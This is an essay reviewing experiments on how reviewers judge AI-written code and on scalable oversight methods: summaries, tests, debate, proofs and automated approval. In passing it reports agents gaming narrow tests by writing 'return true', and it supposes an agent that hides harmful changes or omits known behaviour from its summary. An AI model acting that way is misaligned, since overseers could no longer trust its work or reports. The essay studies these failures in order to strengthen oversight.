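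GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers kept all of those and ended up reporting 50%, they found only about 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the missed issues may also have been harder for people to find. Tufano and colleagues nevertheless concluded that GPT-4's comments had biased the reviewers, who found few planted issues beyond those it had already covered.

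The aided reviewers also tended to comment on the same lines as each other. On teams that require two approvals, a second reviewer who starts from the same AI comments may therefore add less than one who starts from the code.

When the aid left nothing out, anchoring did no visible harm, since reviewers kept its comments and so reported the planted issues. But even then the aid saved no time, since people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The two aided groups took longer on average, but this difference and the small differences in confidence could be due to chance.

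This is an early result with a model now far behind the best. A stronger model would flag more of the serious issues, so the total would probably rise, but nobody knows whether reviewers would search the remaining code any better. The participants also reviewed whole programs rather than changes, and Tufano and colleagues warn that 24 reviews per group may be too few to detect some effects.

No published experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with a stronger model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cited the original comparison as the controlled evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but the average pull request took longer to close.

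A randomized trial at Meta also suggests that aids can add to reviewers' work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches for the code's author. When reviewers could see the patches, total time in review rose by 3.0%, though this could be chance (p = 0.095). Reviewers felt responsible for checking patches based on their own comments, so Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view.

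Seeing something first doesn't always narrow a review. In an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, described by Tufano and colleagues, existing review comments helped people find specific types of bug they would otherwise have missed. A comment about one boundary error could prompt a reviewer to check the other boundaries.

### Descriptions that leave something out

Tufano and colleagues tested review comments, which point to particular problems. A summary describes the whole change, so it may make readers feel more strongly that they already understand the code. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to complete, incomplete or no summaries of AI-written pull requests and counted the faults they found.

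The closest test is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them.

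One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. A correct assertion checked all three properties, and an exact comment described them all. An incomplete comment described the shared elements and the sorting but left out the removal of duplicates. In the terms used for summaries, that comment is faithful but not complete.

People with exact comments were no more accurate than people with no comment. With incomplete comments, they were significantly less accurate than with exact ones. They were also less accurate than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), though this difference was not a formal finding. Yet they were significantly more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale up to 5). They also took longer, so the incomplete comments don't seem to have made them careless. They may have spent the time comparing the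 comment with the assertion, and a comment that matches the code but leaves something out looks like confirmation.

The evidence is modest, because the drop in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.037) and the comments explained single assertions, not changes to a program. It is still a reason to worry about summaries that are true but leave out the important part.

Explanations can also affect whether people use code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers adopted more AI-written JavaScript when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. More adoption is an improvement only if the code is right, so judging a tool by how much code people accept could reward persuasive comments even when the code is wrong.

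### Showing what the code does

An aid can show the values that code produces instead of describing the code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested an editor that continuously displays each variable's value next to the line that sets it. Of the 17 participants, most of them students, eight used this display and nine used the same editor with an ordinary run button. Each person got two tasks with five AI-written solutions to choose from, some or all of them wrong.

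All six failures to validate the code came from the group without the display. In one task, three people accepted a wrong solution, which Ferdowsi and colleagues count as over-reliance. In the other, three ran out of time before they finished checking, which the researchers count as under-reliance.

The difference was not significant for either task. If three failures fell at random among the 17 people, all three would land in the same group about 21% of the time (the reported p-value is 0.206). Across both tasks, the six failures came from five of the nine people without the display, one of whom failed both tasks, and none of the eight with it. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But this calculation combines two different kinds of failure and was made after the results were known, so it only justifies running a larger test.

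The mistakes make the benefit plausible. The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and, in a tie, choose the pair that came first alphabetically. The supplied string had a tie, and the popular wrong solution returned the other pair. Of the three people who accepted a wrong solution, one never ran the code, and the other two ran only one solution and didn't notice the tie. One of those two relied on a comment that falsely claimed the code resolved ties alphabetically. The display showed the two equal counts automatically.

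Like a test, a display of values reveals a bug only if the input triggers it. If the string had contained no tie, every value would have looked right. The display also drew people away from the code. In the second task, people with the display spent 14% of their time in the panel showing the suggested solutions, compared with 30% for the others. Spending less time on the code is efficient if the values reveal the problem, but it could be another form of anchoring if they don't.

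There doesn't seem to be a larger test of live values on AI-written code. Tufano and colleagues mention an experiment with a related aid, a tool that analyzed which parts of a program a change affected. In it, 11 practitioners and students reviewed JavaScript with and without the tool. With it they worked quickly and found more bugs, but the sample was again very small.

### Approving tests in place of code

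A reviewer could also approve examples of what the program should do and let the computer check the code against them. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 programmers, who had to pick the correct solution, if there was one, from a set of candidates. Each set started with one correct solution from a standard benchmark and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. In one version, participants said whether each of two tests should pass, and the tool then removed the solutions inconsistent with their answers. In another, participants had to supply the expected output.

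| | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read five solutions | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Approve or reject tests first | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the expected outputs first | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Both test-based versions reduced the mental effort people reported. Some of the gain came from the tool removing wrong solutions, which left people with fewer to read. That is a real advantage of the method, but it doesn't show that the tests helped people understand the remaining code.

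The method also carries a person's mistakes into the result. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of the people who had to supply it wrote 3, so the tool discarded the correct solution. When the tool proposed 0, everyone agreed, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have objected to 3 either.

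The results from Kaufman and colleagues support this concern. Their participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. They therefore approved about half of the incorrect assertions. If nine out of ten of a model's assertions were correct and people approved them at these rates, about 7% of the approved assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% before review.

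Fakhoury and colleagues mostly asked people to judge concrete cases, such as whether "Hello_world" meets a rule that allows only lowercase letters. Both proposed outputs in that task were wrong, and everyone using the approve-or-reject version noticed. Kaufman and colleagues instead asked participants to judge assertions covering every possible input. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud as they worked. They did better when they could match each part of the assertion with a part of the description. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

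It therefore seems better to ask the shop's staff whether an order of exactly 100 should cost 90 than to ask them to approve a general formula for the discount. No experiment has compared the two kinds of question directly, and someone still has to think to ask about an order of exactly 100.

### When the model is usually right

If most of an agent's earlier changes were good, reviewers can reasonably trust the next one, but that trust makes the rare bad change harder to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators in this position. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, each with two possible answers. People knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

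All participants first answered alone, then questioned the model freely and answered again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| After a conversation only | 69% |
| After arguments for both answers and a conversation | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The conversation helped people, but overall they did worse than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Reading both arguments gave no significant overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong, and they moved less toward the model's answer in general. The accuracy gain came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. Showing both arguments might still be worthwhile in code review, because approving a harmful change can do far more harm than asking an unnecessary question about a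 good one.

Doing more research doesn't necessarily make evaluators less likely to trust wrong answers. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people used the internet to check a model's long answers, and half of the participants also got guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. Code reviewers may keep this advantage for some kinds of knowledge. A reviewer who knows that the shop advertises 10% off orders "of 100 or more" can judge the new price at once, however capable the agent is. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions in their own experiment so that people would have little knowledge of this kind.

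Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. People who saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right. When it was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. They tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. So reviewers who are shown two readings of a code change may still favor whichever comes first.

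The same study tried splitting each question into smaller ones and sending the uncertain parts to people. This didn't help at all on tasks about detecting deception. The model split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but left out the question of whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. A tool that divides a pull request into a list of checks could likewise omit the check that matters.

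### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence on what an aid should show. They asked participants to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and varied how much of a fact-checking assistant's work the participants could see. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

| What people saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
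|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

People shown only the evidence did better than with no assistance when the assistant was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised their score when the assistant was right to 86%, but they then did significantly worse than with no assistance when it was wrong. Overall, the fuller version gave no significant improvement. The participants had read several warnings that the material could be misleading, so warnings don't seem to be enough.

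*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already compared explanations with retrieved passages in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues report that showing people the passages avoided over-reliance there too.

In a later round, however, after people had practiced the task, evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and adding reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were with no help. An aid that works in a one-hour trial may therefore become useless or harmful for someone who reviews code every day.

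Fact-checking also differs from code review because a quotation from a website can settle whether a sentence is true, but a reviewer can't tell from two prices alone which one the shop wants to charge. Evidence can be genuine but selective, as when an agent records the cases it chose to demonstrate.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers often prefer to see the model's account first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar review two of the company's pull requests, one with an assistant that began with a summary and possible concerns, and the other with an assistant that only answered questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' finding that marked lines can distract reviewers from the rest of the code.

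Participants generally preferred the version that began with a summary, especially for large or unfamiliar pull requests. They said it helped them understand the changes faster and review them more thoroughly, but they complained about false alarms and weren't sure they could trust it. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues didn't measure how many faults people found, so the preference doesn't show which version led to better reviews. Reviewers new to the code have the most to gain from a summary, but they are probably also the least able to notice what it omits.

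In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what makes AI-written changes to several files hard to review. When participants voted on which group of problems was most dangerous, trust received 12 of the 17 votes. They complained that agents don't explain their assumptions or the alternatives they rejected, and present safe and risky parts of a change with equal confidence.

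The resulting design has three levels: an overview of the change, an analysis of each file, and a close view of individual pieces of code. It marks files and lines by risk and offers a guided walk-through. The researchers then showed an animated prototype to 43 practitioners, of whom 63% expected it to reduce their review effort and 52% expected it to make judging trust easier. Nobody in the survey reviewed code with it, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. (The team had also discarded 54 other survey responses that appeared to come from language models.)

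Reviewers with too much to read reasonably ask for risk marks, but these marks also directly steer their attention. Accurate marks will help reviewers spend their time well, but if the discount function is marked low-risk because it looks like a routine refactoring, they will have a reason to skip it. We can't tell from the design study how often this would happen. Users' impressions are generally a limited guide. For Rasoi's maps, for example, Sahni and colleagues measured confidence and trust but not accuracy.

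### Choosing what to show first

For the discount change, these results support a display that starts with the request and the evidence: "Order of 100: 90 before, 100 now." The reviewer would decide whether that result was acceptable before opening the agent's summary or another model's verdict. Next to the result, the display would list the inputs tested and the files no tool examined, so the reviewer could see where to look next.

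Some parts have more support than others. Leaving out the verdict helped in fact-checking, at least for people new to the task. Jain and colleagues didn't test delaying the verdict, but they cite work in which asking people for an initial decision before showing AI advice reduced over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after the reviewer has finished, but they didn't test that order either. The idea that listing unexamined files would help is a guess based on how anchoring works.

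Delaying the summary also has a drawback, since reviewers need some orientation before they can read a large change. One compromise would be to begin with what the requester asked for and which parts of the system changed, and hold back claims such as "no behavior change" and "low risk". This would keep some of what the WirelessCar developers liked, but no study shows that it would prevent anchoring.

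*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers, including whether they defer too readily to automation. A useful experiment would plant some faults that the summary mentions and others that it omits, then count how many of each kind reviewers find. It would need to be much larger than most of the experiments above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of omitted faults that reviewers find, researchers would need about 170 independent observations in each group, and results for several faults from the same reviewer wouldn't be fully independent.

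## What better presentation cannot supply

Choosing what to show first can only help a reviewer notice differences that the display includes. This limit applies to summaries, diffs, test reports and written specifications.

### When a good change and a bad one look the same

The argument has four steps:

1. A display turns each change c into something the reviewer sees, D(c).
2. The reviewer decides on the basis of D(c) and what they already know.
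3. If two changes a and b have the same display, so that D(a) = D(b), the reviewer has the same information in both cases and is equally likely to approve either.
4. If a is acceptable and b isn't, the reviewer can't reliably judge both correctly.

Suppose the reviewer approves with probability p after seeing the shared display. The chance of wrongly rejecting a is 1 − p, and the chance of wrongly approving b is p, so the two add up to 1 for any p. A stricter reviewer rejects both a and b more often. Only a display that differs between the two changes can reduce both errors at once.

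In the discount example, the agent might write "refactored, no behavior change" whether the refactoring keeps `>=` or changes it to `>`. Even an expert who reads only that summary can't tell which version it describes. If 2% of changes with that summary do alter behavior, a reviewer who approves them all is right 98% of the time but stops none of the bad ones. Rejecting them all stops every bad change, but also blocks 49 good changes for each bad one.

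The line diff distinguishes these two changes, since only one contains the new operator. But a reviewer who skims past the operator takes in the same information from both, so the argument applies to what reviewers notice as well as to what is on the screen.

The line diff can also look the same whether a change is complete or incomplete. Suppose someone asks an agent to lower the discount threshold from 100 to 80, and the agent edits the rule in the website's checkout. That finishes the job if the checkout has the only copy of the rule, but if the mobile app has its own copy, app customers still have to spend 100. The diff is the same in both cases because it shows only the edited code.

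Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied how well AI reviewers detect missing work. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, and 76 of the failed patches omitted something the issue required. One patch was supposed to make Django reject anything other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent added a check and a test, but the check still accepted the number 1 because Python treats it as equal to `True`.

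Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine such omissions when it saw only the patches. GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Adding the full record of the agent's work did not solve the problem, as another model caught only 17% of omissions that way. These reviewers are old and fairly weak, and a better one might well account for how Python compares 1 with `True`. But the diff alone wouldn't show even a better reviewer whether the mobile app has its own copy of the rule.

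### What a closer look restores, and what it costs

Reviewers can look beyond a single display. They can open the full diff, which shows the difference between `>=` and `>`. They can ask what an order of 100 costs, which also reveals the difference if the answer comes from running both versions and not from an agent that has misread the rule. Or they can open a random sample of diffs, which shows such details for the sampled changes and gives an idea of how often the rest are wrong.

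All of this takes time. The following rates are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison concrete:

- Agents submit 200 pull requests a week, and four contain a harmful behavioral difference that the summary leaves out.
- Reading a summary takes three minutes. Reading a diff properly takes an hour and reveals the difference 60% of the time.
- A question takes two minutes, and five questions about a change have a 20% chance of hitting on the difference.
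- A risk score puts 60% of the harmful changes in the riskiest 10%. (Adams and colleagues give these figures as an example of what Meta's risk score aims for.)
- Differential tests expose 60% of the harmful differences, plus 40 harmless ones a week. Judging each takes five minutes, and reviewers recognize 90% of the harmful ones they see.

| What reviewers do | Hours a week | Harmful changes caught, out of 4 |
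|---|---|---|
| Read every summary | 10 | 0 |
| Read every summary and ask five questions about each change | 43 | 0.8 |
| Read every diff | 200 | 2.4 |
| Read a random 10% of diffs | 20 | 0.24 |
| Read the riskiest 10% of diffs | 20 | 1.44 |
| Judge every difference the tests report | 3.5 | 2.16 |

Under these assumptions, judging test results is by far the best use of a reviewer's time, so displaying them well is very valuable. But the tests show no difference for 1.6 of the four harmful changes, just as they show none for a harmless refactoring. To catch those, reviewers have to return to the more time-consuming methods. Reading every diff would take five people a full working week and would still miss 1.6 of the four harmful changes. It would miss more if the changes were large, since people in Baum and colleagues' experiment found only 35% of the faults in large changes.

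Random sampling can do two things that the other methods can't, despite its poor results in the table. In a year, reviewers would open 1,040 randomly chosen diffs and find about 12 harmful changes, enough to tell whether the rate is closer to 1% or 5%, and whether the tests and risk scores are missing a particular kind of fault. An author also can't avoid a random sample by making a change look safe. But random sampling is slow to catch an agent that keeps hiding harmful changes. If each change has a 6% chance of being caught, the agent would get about 12 into the code before the chance of catching at least one passed 50%.

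More agents make all this harder. If the number of pull requests doubles and reviewers' hours stay the same, the share they can open falls by half.

### What a perfect display would still leave to the reviewer

Even with a display that correctly listed every behavioral difference in plain language, the reviewer would still need to know what the requester wanted. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, describe a common complaint that AI-written code arrives without the reasoning behind it, because no human author formed the intent and there is nobody to ask. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the intent before checking the code against it.

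Sometimes the missing knowledge is a rule from outside the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) reports planting a bug in a function that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The correct reserve was 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, and the bug swapped them. A perfect display would show both numbers, but a reviewer who didn't know the rule might find it natural for jets, as the larger aircraft, to carry more. Claude reviewed the function five times and each time asserted that the swapped values were the official ones.

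The reviewer may also fail to foresee consequences. If the shop lowers its discount threshold from 100 to 80, a display that lists every changed price still can't show that customers who used to add an item to reach 100 will now stop at 80. Consequences are even harder to foresee in AI research, where the code may prepare the data for training a model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a flaw in such work can carry over into the trained model, where it may be undetectable and fixing it means retraining.

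Finally, the reviewer may not understand the work well enough to use the list. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts. They quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging.

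Their remedy is a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. Together, the contributors must show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, though nobody has to explain the inner workings of a trained model. If they fail, they must stop development and any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

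Bodkin and colleagues propose the audits but haven't tested them, and a person can explain a design well without having noticed a changed operator. Still, the audits check whether anyone has understood what the display showed, which a display can't do.

### The same problem in AI safety research

Researchers on scalable oversight have worked on versions of the identical-displays problem for a decade. In 2016 Paul Christiano described the problem of informed oversight, which is how someone can learn enough about the way an AI produced its work to judge that work. For example, an AI asked for an original story might copy an obscure one. The text would be the same if the AI had written it independently, so a reader who didn't know the source couldn't detect the copying.

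The Alignment Research Center gave a starker example in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. An AI protects a diamond in a vault, and people judge its plans by what a camera will show afterwards. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the camera shows the same image as if the diamond were still there. The AI may know whether the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows when people can reward it only for answers that look right to them. An agent that knew about the new price at 100 and left it out of the summary would raise the same problem.

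Most practical proposals try to supply the fact that would distinguish the two cases. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) sorts them into critique, in which a model evaluates another model's output, amplification, which splits a hard task into easier ones, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In a debate about the discount change, one side would gain by pointing out that an order of 100 now costs 100, and the judge could check this by running the code.

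The early experiments, from 2022 to 2024, mostly used question answering, summaries and short programs. In sandwiching experiments, people or models without expert knowledge tried to supervise a more capable model, and researchers compared the results with what experts knew. Guo and colleagues note that in the critique experiments, critic models caught more bugs but often raised trivial objections.

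Guo and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in newer work. They removed one necessary piece from each of 15 correct patches. When they told Llama-3.1-8B what was missing, the share it caught rose from 7% to 100%. A correct critique can be enough for even a weak reviewer, but on real patches nobody knows in advance which critiques are correct. With organized but unchecked evidence, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the bad attempts and 86% of the good ones in a set of 32. If the evidence had been uninformative, the two rates would have been equal, so the five-point gap means the evidence helped very little.

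Results from the projects' official tests made a large difference. With them, two of the six reviewers judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly. This is a best case, since the same tests defined the right answer. Even so, the other four reviewers still made mistakes. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with automatic checks that a team could use in practice, the reviewer rejected 76% of the bad attempts but also 66% of the good ones. Reorganizing the evidence doesn't make up for the lack of reliable checks.

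Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. This seems true of formal debate, but simple critique is widely used under the name of AI code review, where a model comments on work that a person has to judge.

### Specifications written before the code

If the reviewer doesn't know what the requester wanted, one remedy is to write it down first, in a form that a computer can check. For the shop, this could be:

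```
Given an order that totals exactly 100
When the customer checks out
Then the price is 90
```

This has advantages over reading code. The shop's staff can judge it without knowing how to program. They agree on it before the agent starts, so the agent's misunderstanding can't influence it. It also runs on every later version, whatever the change was supposed to do. It takes the same time to read whether the agent writes 10 lines or 10,000.

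Zietsman tested such scenarios against AI reviewers in three small experiments, each with five planted bugs. The scenarios caught all 15. Claude also caught every bug in the first experiment, which used textbook boundary mistakes, so a written scenario may add little for bugs of that kind. The bugs in the later experiments broke specialist conventions, and AI reviewers missed some of these bugs every time. All four reviewers in the third experiment missed a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes. In one early run, comments in the code happened to state the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because they were acting as specifications.

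Zietsman acknowledges that the scenarios had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were. The experiments show that a specification works when it covers the right case, but they don't measure how often people will think of that case.

The identical-displays argument applies here too, since both versions of the discount code would pass a specification that covers only orders of 50 and 200. Someone still has to think about an order of 100, although writing specifications first moves that work to an earlier and better time.

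### Proofs that leave only the theorem to read

A proof can cover every order at once. Guo and colleagues trace the idea to proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, in which an untrusted supplier sends a program together with a proof that a computer can check. A coding agent could do the same. For the shop, the theorem might be:

```
For every total s of 100 or more:  price(s) = 0.9 × s
For every total s below 100:       price(s) = s
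```

A small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof, which might run to thousands of lines. Reviewers don't have to read the proof, or read the code for its pricing behavior, so how much they read depends on the length of the theorem. An agent can't get a false proof past a sound checker by writing persuasively. Of all the responses, this one comes closest to letting people supervise work that is too large or difficult for them to follow.

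However, the theorem has to state the right thing. If its first line began "for every total s above 100" and its second line were missing, both versions of the discount code would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only what it mentions, so code that satisfied both lines could still write customers' home addresses to a log.

People may not be good at spotting such gaps. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognized only about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions they saw, and a theorem is a similar kind of statement. It would help if people wrote the theorem themselves or tested it against particular cases before accepting it.

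### Sending people to the riskiest changes

Meta responded to its shortage of reviewers with RADAR, which approves some changes automatically and sends the rest to people. According to Adams and colleagues, a typical AI-written change must pass several checks. RADAR first excludes certain kinds of code, such as open-source code. A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Next, a language model reads the code and approves it only if every edit belongs to a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from standard prompts, and a prompt qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents for 60 days. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

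RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. After Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the approval rate reached 60.31%. RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

Adams and colleagues warn that the incident figure isn't a causal estimate. RADAR handles the changes that looked safest to begin with. If the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, their incident rate is 13.5 times that of the rest, whoever reviews them. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap. To find out whether automatic approval is as safe as human review, Meta would have to randomly assign eligible changes to one or the other.

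The result does support the more modest claim that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents. Letting people skip those is sensible when thousands of others are waiting. But the language model's safe categories include "refactoring without behavioral change" and added logging. The discount change would look like refactoring, and a change that logs home addresses would look like added logging. The model reads the code and doesn't have to rely on the label, so it might catch both, but if it misses one, a reviewer who never sees the change can't correct the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of approved changes would show how often the model makes such mistakes.

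### Ending human review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of routine changes should stop. Reviewers tend to approve agent-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval provides only the appearance of assurance. Human review also creates a queue that grows as the agents improve. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review each change, and that people review only high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

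The claim that human review gives weak assurance is well supported, since many people miss a changed comparison even in a short diff. The remedy of using agents as reviewers depends on how independent the agents are, but strong models tend to make the same mistakes.

StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, has already stopped having humans review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes the company's "software factory", which has the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Early on, the company's agents learned to pass narrow tests by writing `return true`, so the team wrote scenarios describing how customers would use the software. It often kept these outside the code so that agents couldn't rewrite them. A model estimates what fraction of the scenario runs would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of services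 such as Slack and Google Drive, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour.

This is a serious attempt to replace reading with evidence, and holding back the scenarios keeps the agent from choosing its own demonstration, but McCarthy gives no figures on faults that reached customers. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works.

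*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* provides the best evidence on whether agents can take over review. It tested AI reviewers on changes known to have introduced bugs. The table shows how often the best model, Claude Opus 5, included the bug in its top five comments.

| Bugs in open-source projects | Caught |
|---|---|
| Found by people before the change went in | 79.6% |
| Found by people only afterwards | 64.2% |
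| Both groups | 71.9% |

The second row strongly supports Monperrus, because these bugs had gotten past human review. Progress was also fast. A model from five months earlier caught 47.7% overall, and stronger models have come out since. About 7% of the tasks in a checked sample were invalid, so even a perfect reviewer might not reach 100%.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code at one large company, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the wider project or running the program. Across models, the agents opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time, and they ran code in just 8% of their steps. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request description both described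 what the code was supposed to do.

The benchmark paper also reports that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure combines their separate results. The benchmark was built so that people had caught half of the bugs, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The figure wasn't measured with them working together, and people who read the agent's comments first might find fewer bugs themselves. The paper concludes that the evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes, which seems right for now, though that limit is likely to change.

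Some arguments for human review don't depend on who finds more bugs. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organization, and Debian, an open-source operating system, require a person to review every pull request, partly so that someone is responsible. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the "problem of many hands", in which so many people and systems contribute to a failure that nobody can say who is to blame. In the system it proposes, a person makes every final decision to merge.

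The Stanford article asks who would be liable if a factory's security software failed: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Buyers have no standard for judging software that nobody has read, and the usual contracts still disclaim responsibility, as they did when people wrote every line. The most serious concern in the article is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

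These are good reasons to name someone who answers for a change, but weaker reasons to make that person click "approve" on each one. Approving a change gives the reviewer no new information, and it makes little sense to blame a reviewer who saw only "refactored, no behavior change" for the new price at 100. Responsibility could instead fall on whoever decides which changes may skip review and what evidence those changes need. The Stanford article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and tests, but says nobody has done so yet.

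### Moving the judgment earlier

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026), chief technology officer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Laycock asks why a team would wait until the code is finished to discuss whether it is the right code. The article recommends that people compare alternatives before building one, learn from each other by working in pairs, and agree on the architecture together before writing automatic checks for its important rules. Human review would remain for exceptions, such as a change that crosses a security boundary or one the team isn't confident about.

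The essay replies to Brian Houck of DX, who argues in Engineering Enablement's *what are code reviews even for* that review is how one engineer's understanding of a system becomes the team's. Houck worries about "cognitive and intent debt", a growing gap between what a system does and the organization's understanding of why. The gap builds up through many decisions to automate a review, each of which saves a little time and seems reasonable. Laycock agrees that the gap is a serious problem but doubts that mandatory pull requests do much to prevent it, and wants engineers to "understand systems, not diffs".

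Neither offers a measured comparison. Laycock's case is strongest on intent, because a reviewer who helped decide that orders of exactly 100 should get the discount already knows what no display of the code can show. It is weaker on later mistakes, because a design meeting can't reveal that an agent will type `>` instead of `>=`. The team would still need a test at 100. Early design discussions also seem to be getting less common. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting the code.
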